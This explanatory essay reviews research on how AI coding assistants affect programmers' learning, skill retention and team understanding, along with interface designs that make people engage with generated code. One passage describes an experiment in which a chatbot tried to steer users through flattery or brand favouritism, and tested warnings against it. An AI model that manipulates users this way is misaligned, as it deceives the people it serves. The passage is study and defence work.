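The difference of 0.71 standard deviations on the immediate questions is close to Shen and Tamkin's result. The gap stayed about the same over the two days, so it was not just an effect of testing students while the code was fresh in their minds. However, two days is a short time, and the students had already seen the questions.

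The experiment's test score mixes skill formation with comprehension, because some questions were about general concepts and others were about the students' own solutions. One question asked for a line of code from their submission, and 85% of the web-search group recalled it accurately right away, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group also spent a third less time on the tasks. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, because saving time is part of what the tool does. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether students would have learned as much with ChatGPT if they had spent the eight minutes they saved on studying.

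Other experiments found no loss of learning. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes a trial in which 275 students worked on a programming exercise with ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, or ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise but did not learn more. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners in which AI had no significant effect on retention, immediately or a week later.

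*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) reports two Python experiments, with 107 and 69 students. Students with access to a language model could solve a share of the problems that was 3 to 4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, students who asked for solutions tended to do worse and those who asked for explanations tended to do better. But participants in both studies chose what to ask, so the type of request may not have caused the difference.

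Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on exams that allowed AI, but the difference was −0.06 on exams that barred it, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The average loss in those studies is therefore probably much smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin found. Their trial came out too late for the meta-analysis, which covers studies up to early December 2025. The pooled studies took place in schools and universities, where a teacher usually sets the exercises and students know that an exam is coming, whereas a programmer who picks up a library to close a ticket has no set exercises or exam.

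Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more with AI, though their study wasn't about programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o, then scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students on a test taken without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that result is less certain (p = 0.068). Somewhat more of the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the first gain. Nobody did so in the second session.

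With the same model and in the same amount of time, people thus learned less with AI in one experiment and more in the other. One likely reason is that they had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them according to their performance, while Shen and Tamkin told people to finish quickly. Contractor and Reyes's students spent the same time on the work with or without AI, but the AI group shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching.

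The subject may matter as well. ChatGPT can explain carbon capture about as well as an introductory text, and it can also answer questions. Debugging is more of a practical skill, and people may have to get stuck on some errors to learn it. Asking for an explanation was not enough in the Trio experiment. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for at least one, yet half the group averaged below 40%.

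### Would an agent make the loss larger?

Shen and Tamkin regard their result as a lower bound on the learning lost with coding agents, because an agent needs fewer questions from its user and does more by itself. Some of their participants spent several minutes composing a single question, rereading the instructions as they did, and this may have taught them something. The four delegators, who worked most like an agent's user, scored 28 points lower than the group without AI, which is consistent with their view.

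But the other patterns don't support the idea that learning falls steadily as people do less. The people who debugged with the assistant interacted with it far more than the delegators did, yet learned the least of any group. The delegators also did slightly better than the people who started by asking questions and then gave up on them. With four people in each group, these differences mean little.

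A direct test would have some people learn a library with an agent, some with a chatbot and some without AI, then test them all on new code. The closest study is Balepur and colleagues' comparison of an agent with a chatbot. Its result fits the conjecture, but it measured comprehension rather than skill formation, and its chatbot, unlike Shen and Tamkin's assistant, would not write a whole solution.

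Developers can still work with agents in different ways. *Beyond the Prompt* studied ten experienced developers as they worked through web-interface tasks with a GitHub Copilot agent. Among those who understood the solutions better, 24.4% of prompts gave the agent feedback or redirected it, compared with 16.8% among the rest. Developers who passed more tests used a slightly smaller share of their prompts this way than those who passed fewer. The study was small and the developers chose how to prompt, so it can't show that correcting an agent helps people learn, though developers do have to form an opinion about the agent's code to correct it.

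The conjecture is plausible but untested so far. I think the mechanism is that programmers encounter even fewer errors with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent runs the code and fixes the failures before anyone sees them.

### Learning on the job

Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to an AI, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Somebody who learns three quarters as much from each task would break even by doing a third more of them. The Trio experiment offers little support for this argument. The delegators finished in 19.5 minutes and the group without AI in about 23, so delegators could do roughly 18% more tasks in the same time, but their score was 42% lower. Agents save far more time than that on some jobs, so people who use them could still learn more overall. That also depends on whether the extra tasks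 teach them anything new.

Programmers give mixed reports about their own learning. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 programmers rated their work with and without AI on a five-point scale. Their ratings for "I learn new programming languages" averaged 3.10 with AI and 3.73 without. Twenty-one rated it lower with AI, seven rated it higher and twenty rated it the same. This may partly reflect less need to learn a language when an AI can write it, rather than greater difficulty in learning one. By contrast, some of the 331 Microsoft developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described learning new skills with AI, and 37% described taking on work they couldn't do before. Doing such work with AI does not mean that they could now do it alone. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without a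 technical background to do data science, but the consultants could no longer do it when they lost access to the AI.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, avoided relying on self-reports by studying the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao suggests that the elite contestants used AI to add to their practice, while many others used it to replace practice. The study was observational, and Yao had to infer AI use from users' activity because Codeforces does not record it.

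## Skill loss and lost team knowledge over months of use

Experienced programmers, unlike learners, risk losing an ability they already have. To measure this, researchers would have to test experienced programmers without AI, have some work with agents for months while others kept coding by hand, and then test everyone again. None of the studies of programmers cited here did this. Yao's contest records cover years, but they show some users improving more slowly rather than getting worse. The case for skill loss therefore rests on arguments about practice, programmers' accounts of themselves, and a comparison with medicine.

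### Less practice at writing, and perhaps at reviewing

Programmers used to get practice as a by-product of writing code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, describes them guessing how something might work, trying it, finding out why it failed and searching the documentation, thousands of times. Osmani, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, argues that a task an agent finishes without mistakes gives people little reason to reflect. He worries mainly about people early in their careers, but a veteran who no longer meets errors also loses practice at tracking them down.

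Programmers who delegate also weigh fewer designs. Someone who builds the cancel button by hand has to decide where to enforce the deadline and may consider two or three places, whereas an agent shows her one working version. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion in which one participant described being blind to the alternatives after skipping that exploration. The participant said "I'm just not brilliant anymore", but still considered the solution a proper one.

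People may also remember less. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) interviewed an engineer who used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details immediately when talking to colleagues, but now asks the AI.

Reviewing may suffer too, even though people who approve agents' work all day read a lot of code. One Anthropic engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising. A good reviewer also notices what is missing, which requires some idea of what the code should have looked like. Osmani (2026) points out in *Cognitive Surrender* that somebody who never formed a view of their own has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. Anthropic calls the problem the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise the AI and may lose those skills by using it.

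*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on research into other kinds of automation, makes the same argument about human oversight of agents in general. Better agents could make the problem worse. Osmani has found it harder to stay alert as obvious errors become rarer, according to a Chinese news report on one of his posts (凤凰网, *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”*, 2026). Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty.

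How much we should worry about skill loss depends largely on whether reading code is enough to maintain a skill that programmers built by writing it. I suspect reading maintains some parts of the skill, such as following someone else's logic, better than others, such as diagnosing a failure from scratch.

### What engineers say about their own skills

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used its model Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The models they used are now far out of date, and Claude Code typically took about 20 actions in a row before it needed human input. Programmers who hand over day-long tasks in December 2026 probably get less practice than these engineers did.

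The engineers disagreed about how this was affecting their skills. Some worried that their skills were fading, and a few deliberately did tasks by hand to stay sharp, even when they knew that Claude could do them. Another said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," but did not mind because the skills could come back and were no longer needed. One had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts. Others thought they were learning faster because they could test more ideas.

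These interviews are good evidence of what engineers worry about, but they don't show how common erosion is. Anthropic does not report how many people noticed it. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. The answers were not anonymous, so some employees may have kept quiet about harms from their employer's product.

People may not notice that they have lost a skill, or may think they have lost one when they are only slow at an unfamiliar task. Confidence is a poor guide when AI is involved. Osmani describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 73% of the time. Access to the AI made participants more confident, even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong.

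Osmani predicts that unused skills will disappear "probably faster than you might guess" (TechRadar, *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*, 2026). He is well placed to see how programmers use agents, but he gives no measurements to support this.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The closest measured case of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on.

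The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

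But the centres' workload also grew. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) suggested that the extra work alone could have lowered detection. The expert also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

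The results with AI switched on also give some reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the 28.4% from before they had any AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was making up for a decline it had caused. Alternatively, adenomas may have been rarer among the second group of patients, or busier doctors may have missed more of them, with or without AI.

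Pedersen, Mori and colleagues later followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is a rougher measure than counting those with adenomas because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

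| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors' decline may therefore be temporary. If so, they may have been less attentive on days without AI, rather than less able.

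The Norwegian trial does not rule out skill loss, though. Its 95% interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

This suggests that experienced programmers could lose skill too, but I would not use it to estimate how much. Doctors using AI still steer the camera and inspect the whole bowel themselves, while programmers using an agent can hand over nearly all of the code writing. But spotting polyps depends heavily on attention, which can lapse in a day, while much of programming depends on knowledge that may fade more slowly.

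### Cognitive debt in a person and in a team

A team can stop understanding its software even if all its members are as skilled as ever. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a person or team understands of their software and what they need to understand to work on it. The programmer who cannot say where the booking site enforces its deadline has such a gap only if she needs to work on that code, for example to change the deadline. Even then, the team may have no gap if a colleague knows the answer and is available.

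Other authors use "cognitive debt" differently. Oertel and colleagues trace one meaning to an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with or without ChatGPT. In that experiment, the term means a decline in a person's own engagement and abilities, which is closer to skill erosion. The difference between skill erosion and a gap in understanding matters in practice, because people can close the gap by studying the code but need practice to restore a faded skill. Some authors also reserve "comprehension debt" for one person's gap in understanding and "cognitive debt" for the team's.

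Storey, who treats cognitive debt as something a team has, proposed a model in March 2026 that includes it alongside technical debt and intent debt. Technical debt is in the code and makes the code harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people's heads and makes it harder to reason about a change. Intent debt is in documents, tests and other records that fail to explain what the system is for and why it is the way it is.

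The booking site could have all three kinds of debt. It has technical debt if the 24-hour limit appears separately in five files, because anyone who changes the limit has to find them all. The team has cognitive debt if nobody on it knows about the five files. The site has intent debt if nobody recorded why groups have a 48-hour limit, and the next programmer or agent may then remove that rule to simplify the code.

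In Storey's model, each debt can worsen the others. A team that doesn't know why a rule exists can't form an accurate picture of the system, so it makes poor changes, which leave the code harder to understand. AI agents can tidy up code and write tests, so technical debt may fall while cognitive and intent debt grow.

Storey's main example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who built software quickly, then got stuck in week eight when simple changes kept breaking other things. They blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. This lack of understanding plausibly caused the trouble, but student teams had similar problems long before AI, and one anecdote can't show how much the AI contributed.

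The model is more useful for choosing a remedy. Writing down the reason for the 48-hour rule reduces intent debt, but the team still won't understand the rule until someone reads the note. Storey therefore warns against letting AI write explanations that nobody uses to build their own understanding. Storey also lists warning signs, including changes with unexpected results, reluctance to touch parts of the system, newcomers who are slow to settle in, and uncertainty about who knows what.

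### Being responsible for code one does not understand

van Heesch and colleagues treat cognitive debt as a matter of responsibility. In July 2026, they led a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference in Germany. They define the debt as accepting, deliberately or gradually, that one does not fully understand parts of a system one is responsible for. They distinguish this from losing a skill, which the group also discussed. One participant compared programmers with airline pilots, who must do some of their flying without the autopilot.

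On this view, a highly skilled programmer can accumulate cognitive debt in an afternoon by approving an agent's decisions. The researchers propose three ways this happens. Programmers accept a decision because it looks plausible and the possible damage seems limited, or they think about it too briefly to remember it. In the third case, the agent asks for confirmation so often that they click through, as most of us do with cookie banners. The researchers call this last habit "fly-by approval". These explanations are their interpretation of the discussion, and they did not test them.

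The group agreed that a human must remain accountable. One participant said, "It should never be 'the AI did it'." But not everyone thought accountability requires understanding every line. One was content not to know how a component worked inside if it was well contained and its behaviour could be measured from outside. The group thought people should check more closely where they are less certain and where a mistake would be harder to undo. For the booking site, that would mean reading the refund code carefully and perhaps skimming the photo gallery layout code.

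This also takes someone's time. Participants doubted that one person could credibly take responsibility for a very large system that AI maintains. They suggested that a company would need either enough staff to oversee it or an AI supplier that pays for the damage.

These views came from a small and unusual group. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 12 held academic positions, and only three used AI continuously for nearly all their professional tasks. People who attend a conference on software design probably care more than most about understanding their systems.

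### Seventy-six accounts of lost understanding

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) compiled the broadest collection of practitioners' experiences. They searched for articles about lost understanding in AI-assisted development, scored each one on criteria including expertise, evidence and objectivity, and kept 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. The rest were five preprints, an industry report and a technical document.

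In these accounts, the losses have causes beyond individual carelessness. Agents write code faster than people can understand it, and the agents lack knowledge that the team never wrote down. Reviewers have more code to read, so they spend less time discussing why it is written the way it is, and review stops spreading knowledge around the team. Managers who reward speed make this worse, as does messy code, which is harder to understand.

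The damage often goes unnoticed until someone has to change or repair the software. In one source's account, a ten-minute fix became a four-hour investigation because nobody understood the system. Other sources describe engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust, newcomers who cannot find anyone to explain a decision, and a few experts who end up with all the difficult work. Some people also report anxiety and a weaker sense that the work is theirs.

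Most of the proposed remedies are familiar:

- To prevent the debt, teams can keep changes small enough to review, write down the reasons for them, keep AI away from the riskiest decisions, and have someone explain the code before merging it.
- To detect it, they can track how long they take to recover from failures, or check every few months whether two engineers can explain each heavily edited file.
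- To repay it, they can program in pairs, walk through the code together, rotate who looks after what, or have an AI quiz them.

I find the check with two engineers more promising than the recovery times, because it tests understanding directly. Recovery can be slow for many reasons, such as poor monitoring or too few staff.

The review can't show how common cognitive debt is, since the researchers searched for people who write about it. A programmer who has used agents for a year without trouble is unlikely to publish an article about it. The researchers acknowledge this kind of bias and deliberately do not count how often each theme appears. The accounts also lack comparison groups, so they don't show whether the remedies work. Latif and colleagues say no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

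The sources are also less independent than one might expect from their number. The largest group appeared in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey made the term popular. Storey is a co-author of the review, and two of Storey's posts are among its sources. Another source's warning about supervising Claude repeats a sentence from Anthropic's study word for word. Tavantzis and colleagues excluded articles that only restated Storey's position, but people who read the same few texts may still describe their own experience in the same way.

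### The comparison with assembly language

Some engineers reply that programmers have given up skills before. Early programmers often wrote in assembly language, where each line corresponds to almost exactly one processor instruction. Compilers took over that work, and most programmers today could not do it by hand. Several people in Anthropic's study saw the move to agents as a similar change. One had been glad to learn how to build basic data structures by hand, but did not miss doing it. Another pointed out that the earlier change led most engineers to lose their deep understanding of how programs handle memory.

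The comparison is a good reason to doubt that every lost skill is a harm. Practice takes time, and people are right to stop practising what they no longer need. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a report on a roundtable, predicts that agents will hold the engineering knowledge while humans hold the knowledge of the organisation. In the booking example, somebody still has to know what the centre has promised to groups, but perhaps nobody needs to remember how the date library works.

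But a compiler translates a language with precise rules, so the source code already specifies what the program should do. A request in English often leaves details out, as the request for a cancel button did when it gave no deadline. Teams also keep their source code and can compile it again, whereas with agents they often keep the generated code and lose the conversation that led to it, so the next programmer has to work from the code.

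Most importantly, teams ask programmers to approve an agent's code before each release, but not a compiler's output, because agents still make mistakes that tests miss. As long as reviewers are responsible for catching those mistakes, they need the skill to do it. The engineer who thought faded skills could come back may be right, and the Norwegian doctors offer some support, but a programmer has no time to relearn them at night while the site is losing payments.

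These differences could shrink. If teams write precise specifications and agents meet them reliably, programmers may read generated code as rarely as they now read assembly. This will probably happen sooner for some code than for the rest. The sports centre could stop reading the code behind its photo gallery long before it stops reading the code that issues refunds.

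## Making people work with generated code before they use it

In the Trio experiment, the two people who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions had the highest quiz scores, but they had chosen to ask. An interface can instead withhold the code, or the button that accepts it, until the person completes a task involving the code. Researchers can then randomly assign people to different tasks and test what they learned.

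To illustrate the experiments, suppose the sports centre's site needs a list of customers who can still cancel, and an AI writes this Python function. Times are in hours since midnight on Monday.

```python
def can_still_cancel(bookings, now):
    names = []
    for name, start in bookings:
        if start - now >= 24:
            names.append(name)
    return names
```

The function starts with an empty list, goes through the bookings one at a time, and adds the customer's name if the booking starts at least 24 hours from now. At 10:00 on Monday, which is hour 10, a customer who has a court booked for hour 34 has exactly 24 hours left and can still cancel.

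### Why a required action might help

People usually remember something better if they produced it than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. A programmer who has to work out the comparison in the fourth line before seeing it should be more likely to remember it next week. The effect may explain why Balepur and colleagues' students recognised code they had written much better than code an agent had written. Experiments also need to test whether people can use what they remember, for example to write the next function.

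Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. It tends to slow forgetting, and its advantage over rereading often appears only after some days. A question about the function gives this practice only if the code is hidden. If the six lines are still on the screen, the programmer can find the answer by reading, which may help her understand the function but exercises her memory much less.

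In self-explanation, a programmer explains each step of a solution, so she has to connect it to the purpose of the whole and may discover that she can't. She may read `>= 24` fluently and then find, when she tries to explain why it isn't `> 24`, that she doesn't know what the centre promised a customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which explaining made students engage more with worked examples. It also cites studies in which students who explained code well tended to write it well, though that is only a correlation.

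Something similar seems to happen when people take advice from an AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe three nutrition experiments by Gajos and others, in which people learned more from an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation and they had to reach the conclusion themselves.

Only some of the effort an interface demands teaches the programmer anything. If she has to drag `return names` into place, she must think about whether the function should stop after the first booking or after the last, but she must also aim the mouse, which teaches her nothing about Python. How much of the effort is useful depends on the person as well as the design. An expert who sees immediately where the line belongs does only the mouse work, while a beginner may spend so long guessing how to use the interface that he stops thinking about bookings.

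### Forcing functions for AI advice

Doctors used forcing functions, which can interrupt a quick judgement, before designers of AI systems did. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must first exclude an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Several experiments had found that people didn't spot an AI's mistakes when it explained its recommendations, though many researchers had hoped they would. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations may improve.

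They tested this with pictures of meals. Participants recruited online had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

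The two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and its explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence level when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs held the recommendation back. One showed it only if the participant clicked a button, another showed it only after the participant had made a choice, which they could then revise, and the third first displayed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. Some participants had no AI for part of the experiment. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each design.

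| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

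Over-reliance fell clearly for the choice of ingredient (p = .003), but the drop for the complete swap could easily be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people who had no AI.

The forcing functions also didn't raise overall scores. If people did better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and the total stayed the same, they must have done slightly worse on the rest. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% in the ordinary designs. That loss may be chance, but if it is real, forcing functions become less worthwhile as the AI improves, because people have fewer errors to catch and more good advice to second-guess. They could still be worth using where one missed error does far more harm than several needless corrections.

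The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than waiting. None of them required an explanation, although Kazemitabaar and colleagues later described them as making users explain why they accepted or rejected the advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the ordinary ones. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. The best evidence of a trade-off is correlational. People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system often, were less likely to find the right answer when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but ratings did not differ significantly between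 the individual forcing designs.

Ratings don't reliably show what helps people. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but did better on tests after active teaching.

They also asked participants four questions about need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median. People with high scores followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time in the ordinary designs and 57% with a forcing function. For people with low scores, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. Their rates were lower because they made more mistakes of their own, which left them fewer chances to make the AI's.

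Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less, but the evidence for this is not very strong. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high on enjoying thinking improved from 8% to 29% at choosing the right ingredient, and low scorers improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more on complete swaps, where high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to about 6%. However, high scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers were indifferent. If a company asked its keenest programmers whether to keep a forcing function, they might therefore advise against it even though it had helped them.

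### Mixed results in later experiments

Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into those judgements, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

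One possible reason is that the participants had less information to check the AI's answer against. A person who looks again at a photograph of a meal can see the potatoes that the AI missed. Someone who reconsiders a patient's risk of violence can't see the answer that way, so a pause may only give them time to find reasons for the AI's opinion. Programmers face both situations. Careful reading of the function would expose the mistake if the AI had written `now - start`, but it would not reveal the clause that gives groups a 48-hour deadline.

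Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a different kind of interruption on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Participants who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations it was steering them towards. Those who were warned by a cartoon dog as soon as the software detected an attempt followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other figure. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that writing helped or hurt a little, but it doesn't support the idea that warnings work better when people have to respond to them.

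Explaining less can also make people over-rely on AI more. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested an answer with a full explanation, a partial one that left people to work out the rest, or no explanation. People over-relied on wrong answers least with the full explanation, more with the partial one, and most with none.

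This seems inconsistent with the earlier experiments in which explanations didn't help, but the difference may be how much work an explanation saves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Adding up the distances along a path that is already written out is quick. So if the aim is only to stop people accepting wrong answers, making the answers easy to check may do as much as making people think. *Who Does What?*, on the roles people give to language models, also mentions research in which forcing functions may have made people defer more, and cites physicians' fatigue with alerts.

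Learning is another matter, because a person can check an answer quickly and still be unable to produce it the next day.

### Seven techniques applied to one function

One way to protect learning is to stop the AI from giving solutions. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students who had used an ordinary AI model did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had one, but those whose AI had safeguards for learning did not. However, Kazemitabaar and colleagues expect learners to keep using unrestricted models, which are quick and available everywhere, so the researchers let the AI write the whole solution and made students work with that solution before they could use it.

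In their baseline, the AI shows the finished function and an explanation, much as ChatGPT does, and the student can read as little of either as he likes. They designed seven alternatives, each of which fills the screen until the student completes it.

In the simplest technique, the generated function appears as grey text, like an autocomplete suggestion, and the student has to type over every character. As the student types an expression such as `start - now`, a note underneath explains it, and a comment beside the line describes what the line contributes to the function. Wrong characters turn yellow, and after two failed attempts the tool moves on. Earlier research had found that typing over worked examples helped learners because they could not just paste them.

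In the code puzzle, the student gets the six lines jumbled and without indentation, and drags them into place. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, so he also has to decide how far to indent each line. If he puts `return names` inside the loop, the function will stop after the first booking. One button checks only whether the whole arrangement is right, and another shows which lines are out of place and which way to move them. Teachers have used such exercises, called Parsons problems, for years. In the research that Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite, students spent less time on them than on writing code from scratch and learned as much.

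In another technique, the AI adds three or four errors to the code and the student fixes them. In this function, the AI might swap `start` and `now`, change `>=` to `>`, and move the last line into the loop. The student can edit and run the code, ask which lines are still wrong, and get hints that become more direct until they reveal the correction. Earlier research suggested that examples with mistakes help advanced learners but can overwhelm beginners.

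The student can also write the code from pseudocode, a description of the steps in ordinary language. He sees a heading such as "Select the bookings", opens it to find "keep the name if the booking starts at least 24 hours from now", and writes the Python in an empty editor. The AI checks his attempt. If he gets stuck, the first hint is about syntax and the next shows the code.

In the remaining techniques, the student answers questions about the code. For example, he might see the complete function with its fourth line highlighted and have to explain why the comparison includes exactly 24 hours. A language model scores his typed answer from 0 to 5 and comments on it. There are three to five questions, and he gets three attempts at each before the tool shows the right answer. This is close to an explanation gate, except that a student who fails three times still gets to use the code.

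Alternatively, the tool hides the function and has the student choose what should happen next, from options such as making an empty list, sorting the bookings and deleting the old ones. When he picks the empty list, the tool shows `names = []` with a note on why it is needed, followed by a question about the next step. This continues until he has uncovered the whole function. Kazemitabaar and colleagues call this technique Lead-and-Reveal. It relies on the generation effect more directly than the other techniques do, although picking an option from a list is a weak form of generation.

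Finally, the student can trace the code. The tool shows the function with sample data, such as bookings for Ana at hour 30 and Ben at hour 34, with the current time set to hour 10. He steps through the function line by line and watches the variables change. At some points the tool stops and prompts him to predict a value, such as what `names` will contain after the second booking. The answer is a list with only Ben, because Ana's booking is just 20 hours away.

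### Better scores, but too few students

In the first experiment, 82 students from a university course on data structures used either the baseline or one of the seven techniques. The groups had 10 or 11 students each and similar average scores on an earlier test. The students worked through four tasks with the AI, two on stacks, which return the newest item first, and two on queues, which return the oldest first. The tool used GPT-4, but the researchers generated its solutions in advance so that everyone got the same code.

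After a short questionnaire, the students had up to 20 minutes for each of two new tasks without AI, which the first author marked. The tasks were very similar to two they had just done, but came without starter code. The experiment therefore measured skill formation within a single session, not how well the students understood the code they had accepted.

The paper gives exact averages for the baseline and the three best techniques:

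| Technique | Average score | Gain over the baseline, adjusted for the earlier test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.5 | – | – |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 26.8 | .058 |
| Code puzzle | 54.1 | 22.8 | .108 |
| Tracing | 54.1 | 21.8 | .123 |

The averages for the other techniques appear only in a chart. Answering questions about visible code, the method closest to a quiz, scored lower than the three techniques in the table. At least one technique scored no better than the baseline.

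Lead-and-Reveal's 27-point gain would be very large, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues made seven comparisons, which made a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so they required a p-value below .007. The p-value for Lead-and-Reveal was above even the usual threshold of .05. It implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 54, so the true effect might be very large or zero.

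Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 153 students for a good chance of detecting the differences. This assumes the true differences are as large as the ones they observed. But the best result out of seven small groups is likely to be partly luck, so they would probably have needed more students.

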